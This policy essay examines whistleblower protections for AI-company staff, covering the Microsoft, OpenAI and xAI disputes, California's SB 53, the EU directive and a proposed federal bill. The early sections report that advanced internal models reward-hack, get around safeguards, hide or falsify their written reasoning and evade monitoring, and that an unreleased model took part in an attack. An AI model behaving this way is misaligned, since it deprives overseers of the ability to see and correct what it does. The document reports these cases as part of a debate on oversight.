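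In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone. Researchers inside the company have a related problem because they depend on executives who can set a lower standard next time.

### Doubts about models nobody outside can use

A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer thought their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

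They worried more about control than misuse. More capable models find more ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra lends this some support. The company released the model despite finding that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

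Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the debate is real, but not how many employees share these fears. The two companies employ thousands of people, and the most worried have the strongest reason to talk to a reporter. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Employees would have less need to talk to Axios if they believed they could stop an unsafe release.

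OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson is right about internal models, since an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work while the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Employees who persuade a company to cancel a launch may therefore leave much of the danger in place.

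Anthropic also said it had delayed *pre-training* for a recent model to allow for more security. Pre-training is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, so delaying it holds up the model itself and not just its release. That is closer to what the most worried employees want. But Mills does not report that employees asked for the delay, and Anthropic's leaders had their own technical reason to order it, because a more capable model is more dangerous if it escapes or is stolen.

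## Whistleblower law tested on three disputes

Researchers who could easily get a job at a rival can criticise their employer without much legal help. Most other staff need legal protection if a company punishes them for raising a warning. US law usually protects people who report illegal conduct, but a product can be dangerous without breaking the law. Disputes at Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI show how much can depend on whether a warning is about illegal conduct or only about danger.

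### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. He did not work on the product. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the tool had given him images of teenagers with assault rifles, underage drinking and drug use, and sexualised women in violent scenes. Jones told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete it, and he did.

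Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general in January 2024, and to the FTC and Microsoft's board in March. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone.

Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such concerns and encouraged employees to use them. OpenAI said it had investigated Jones's report and found that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Within days of CNBC's article, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had produced the images. Jones's internal reports had apparently achieved less in three months. There is no public report that Microsoft dismissed him or that the FTC acted on his letter.

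### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president of product policy and led the team that wrote the rules for how people may use its products. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed it, partly because she doubted the safeguards against child-exploitation material. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to Futurism, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

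OpenAI told its safety VP that it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that she called the allegation "absolutely false" and that OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute.

In March 2026, OpenAI put adult mode, which she had opposed, on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the feature and that its age checks had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, the checks would have let through about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users. Investors also objected, and The Next Web's *OpenAI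 shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the decision as OpenAI's third big product reversal in a week. It is therefore hard to say how much the staff objections contributed.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. From December 2024 he reported to Jimmy Ba, one of the company's founders. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed on 9 June, alleges that he repeatedly warned Ba and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, about the company's chatbot, Grok, which he feared could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed strengthening tests for biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He also told Ba that Grok was biased against some racial groups.

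Ba allegedly answered such concerns with "AI safety is useless". Kim planned to present his work to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025, but Ba dismissed him in a meeting on the 15th. Kim alleges that Ba made a series of accusations in that meeting and then withdrew them.

If Kim's complaint is accurate, a manager kept a warning from reaching the company's leaders by dismissing the person who was about to deliver it. But Kim's lawyers wrote the complaint to win a case, and they place the blame on one manager, saying that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. Hendrycks, an important possible witness, is also Kim's colleague, since Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks leads. xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally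 Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). There is no published ruling on Kim's claims.

### What California protects

California has two relevant laws. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, whether to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, created safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, so employees can now also report a company for breaking those duties, for example by misleading the public about its safety framework.

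SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", whose job is "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it comes from a *catastrophic risk*. That means a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

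- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out how much the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes. A risk of 49 deaths is too small to count, and a cyberattack directed by a person does not count at any size. If an employee had good evidence that a flattering chatbot would contribute to 200 suicides over a year, SB 53 would not protect a warning about them as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would happen one at a time and by none of the three routes in the definition.

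Nobody yet knows exactly who counts as a "covered employee." LawAI thinks the term could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The term clearly leaves out most contractors, though AI companies often use them to test models.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must give covered employees an anonymous channel for internal reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell its officers and directors about reports and responses every quarter. This is better than a complaint that stays with one manager. However, the law does not forbid a company from working out who sent a report, which may be easy if only a dozen people could have known about the problem.

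Late concessions sharply narrowed the protections, leaving only selected safety staff covered for reporting the most serious risks, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in September 2025 that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the latest amendments. Another change strengthened the bill by halving the death threshold, which an earlier committee analysis put at more than 100.

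"Illusion" is too strong a word for the result. LawAI explains that employees can use the remedies already in the Labor Code, including court orders to stop retaliation, although another critical article, in Tech Policy Press, complains that the law lacks a proper set of remedies. The state's fine for retaliation is the weak point. It is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every eleven minutes or less. An employee could win far more in damages, but would have to sue to get them.

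SB 53 also has critics who think it protects too much. *More on SB 53* argues that its whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and that California already had significant general protections. The second point is correct for reports of lawbreaking, but it doesn't address an employee who discovers, before any law has been broken, a way for a model to help with a biological weapon.

### The European rules

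The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, job applicants, volunteers and former staff as well as employees. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not, although couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied expressly to breaches of the EU's AI Act. That Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who reports that a company skipped this work is reporting a breach, even if the model has harmed nobody. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. Some dangers that would be lawful in most American states are therefore legal violations that staff can report in the EU.

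For example, Kim's complaint alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened. An xAI employee in Dublin who reported something similar today would have a strong claim to protection, but one in Palo Alto probably would not, because the directive works through EU countries' national laws. The Palo Alto employee could still use the anonymous reporting tool that the European Commission's AI Office has run since November 2025, but might have to rely on American law to keep the job.

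### The proposed federal law

No equivalent federal law is in force. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

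The bill had been in a Senate committee since the day Grassley introduced it and was still there in June 2026, with six cosponsors, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If the final text leaves out the amendment, the proposal will probably have to be reintroduced, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

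Other bills differ on whistleblower protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, has a whistleblower section. The FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), has none, yet it would override SB 53. If Congress passed it unchanged, covered employees in California could lose protections without gaining new ones.

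Grassley's bill has a flaw that particularly affects warnings inside a hierarchy. It protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that, under this wording, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. No comparable law requires both. A company could also defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a meeting or a promise to fix the problem next quarter.

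The bill's drafters may have wanted employees to give a company the chance to act first, which is a sensible aim. But Congress could achieve that more simply by asking employees to report internally unless they had reason to fear retaliation or immediate harm. Gitau and colleagues belong to two organisations that campaign on AI risk and whistleblowing, and they want the bill to pass even without their changes.

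### Applying the laws

The table treats each law, including the proposed one, as if it had been in force where and when the employee worked.

| Law | Jones, Microsoft | Beiermeister, OpenAI | Kim, xAI | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risks | Person: no, his job was elsewhere. Risk: no | Person: arguable. Risk: yes for weapons, no for bias | Employee: the report contributed to the punishment. Company: clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
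| California Labor Code | Person: yes. Risk: only if he reasonably thought Microsoft was breaking a law, such as by misleading parents | Person: yes. Risk: probably for child-exploitation material, not for erotica for adults | Person: yes. Risk: only if he reasonably thought xAI was breaking a law | Same as SB 53 |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Person: yes. Risk: possibly, under consumer law | Person: yes. Risk: possibly, if the safeguards fell short of a legal duty | Person: yes. Risk: probably for weapons | Employee: they made a report and suffered harm. Company: it had justified grounds |
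| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Person: yes. Risk: doubtful | Person: yes. Risk: arguable for harm to minors | Person: yes. Risk: probably for weapons | Employee: the report contributed to the punishment, and for dangers, that the company responded badly. The burden then shifts to the company |

SB 53 does little to help any of the three. Jones raised his concerns two years before it took effect, and Microsoft is based in Washington state. Courts there let employees sue over dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but this protection is less certain than SB 53's. He would also need to show that Microsoft had punished him. xAI dismissed Kim more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he is suing under the Labor Code. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in the law's first days, but her objections did not concern the risks the law covers.

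The rules of proof in the last column could decide a case with mixed motives. Suppose a court thinks it 70% likely that a warning contributed to a dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. If the employee had to prove that the warning made the difference, they would lose, because the chance that it did is only 40%. Under California's rules, the employee needs to show only that the warning probably contributed. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That standard is much higher than 60%, so the employee wins. Courts do not calculate with percentages like these, but who has to prove what matters a great deal to an employee who cannot see the company's records.

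California also presumes retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this with evidence of another reason. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Beiermeister lost her job within weeks of objecting, so the timing would help her. Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in the federal bill.

These rules help only an employee whose warning counts as protected. If Beiermeister said that ChatGPT would show illegal material to children, OpenAI might have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. If she said only that erotica would be bad for users, the law would not require OpenAI to explain her dismissal.

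### When a dangerous product is lawful

Kim told xAI that Grok might help someone build a weapon. For that warning to be protected, his lawyers have to argue that he reasonably believed the company was on course to break a law, and his complaint cites arms control, consumer protection and internet regulation. A court might agree, but an engineer who is worried about anthrax should not need to know arms control law before speaking to a manager.

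Legislators have a reason to prefer reports of lawbreaking to warnings about danger. A judge can compare a company's conduct with a statute, but colleagues may honestly disagree about whether a product is too dangerous. Every launch carries some risk. If any objection to a launch gave an employee legal protection, managers might hesitate to dismiss poor performers who had once complained.

These are good reasons for requiring a serious and specific danger, but weaker ones for requiring a violation of the law. Whistleblower protection lets employees keep their jobs after telling someone who can investigate, but it does not let them stop a launch, so a mistaken warning only takes up some investigators' time and perhaps annoys a manager. Courts also have experience with the broader standard, because US law has for decades protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger".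 Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken this to require a catastrophe. New York applies a similar standard to private companies. The federal bill is better than SB 53 on this point, as long as its drafters remove the clause about the company's response.

Privacy warnings usually have firmer legal support than safety warnings because more laws cover personal data. The engineer whose chat assistant gave out home addresses could reasonably think that the leak broke data-protection law. California's Labor Code would protect that engineer for telling the team lead, without requiring proof that anyone might die. The EU directive also lists data protection among its subjects. European law gives data protection officers, who oversee compliance with privacy rules, further protections that no rule gives to heads of AI safety. Companies may not dismiss or penalise a data protection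 officer for doing that job, and the officer must report directly to the highest level of management.

Which law an employee uses still matters. A federal statute about financial wrongdoing did not cover Attaullah Baig's privacy warnings at WhatsApp, however serious they may have been.

### Confidentiality agreements and the "right to warn"

Contracts can silence an employee before any question of retaliation comes up. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, would not sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. The documents set out the penalty in advance, whereas most employees who hold back a concern fear something that only might happen to them.

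OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and the company released former employees from the promise. Press coverage led to the release, and Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered little protection.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

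- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned pay for making it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks in public while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. SB 53 has since met some of these demands. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, and it provides for an anonymous channel. Grassley's bill would prevent companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against people who had made protected reports.

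That last protection may not help an employee who is deciding whether to speak, because she may read the agreement without knowing that a court would refuse to enforce it. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to forbid companies from discouraging reports at all, as a Securities and Exchange Commission rule already does for reports of securities violations. Federal law lets people give trade secrets to the government or a lawyer in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, so once again an employee with evidence of a danger that breaks no law is not covered.

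Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects employees who warn the public. The EU directive does in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Companies can fairly object that a public warning may reveal a weakness to attackers or competitors, and that an employee who is wrong cannot take the warning back. Protecting public warnings about imminent danger would still be reasonable if employees had to leave out details that others could misuse.

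These rules do not clearly cover outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher who tests a developer's model while working for another organisation is not the developer's employee and often not its contractor either. The federal bill would not protect that researcher from the developer. These laws may also be of limited use to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 over contact with outsiders, partly because talking to an evaluator is different from talking to a regulator.

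### Channels that record a concern and channels that settle it

Most employees would rather have someone fix the problem than win a lawsuit, but a company can receive and record every concern without changing its decision. Microsoft told Jones to use its internal channels, although he had already reported the images internally and the product stayed on sale.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a different channel for a hypothetical government project to build highly advanced AI. Technical staff could dissent anonymously through a representative who would argue their case. The channel would have to resolve disagreements as well as report them. The proposal is untested in AI, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had something similar for its own staff. When an employee formally disagrees with a safety decision, a panel not involved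 in the decision reviews the objection, a senior official answers in writing, and the employee can appeal.

In the earlier example of the leaked home addresses, if the company only records concerns, the engineer files a report on Monday and receives a reference number. The product ships on Friday, and the directors see the report in a quarterly summary two months later. If the company must resolve concerns, someone outside the product team has to rule before Friday on whether to fix the leak, narrow the launch or accept the risk, and sign a statement of the reasons. The executive can still decide to ship, but only after dealing with the warning.

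SB 53's channel falls between the two. Monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors make a concern harder to forget, but the law sets no deadline for a decision and does not delay a release until one is made. It also requires only a "reasonable" process. LawAI warns that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, or even an executive accused in the report.

If a company had to settle every objection before launch, employees could use the rule to delay projects they disliked, and reviewers would spend time on trivial complaints. The company could limit both problems by holding up a launch only for objections about irreversible harm and giving the reviewer five working days to rule on the rest. Like a privacy reviewer, the person who rules on objections should not report to the manager whose launch is at stake.

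Outsiders can seldom check which kind of channel a company has. Of the six companies AIWI assessed in 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic's published route covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights but not to publish their internal procedures. Publishing them would be a small burden and would let engineers read the rules at home instead of asking a colleague.
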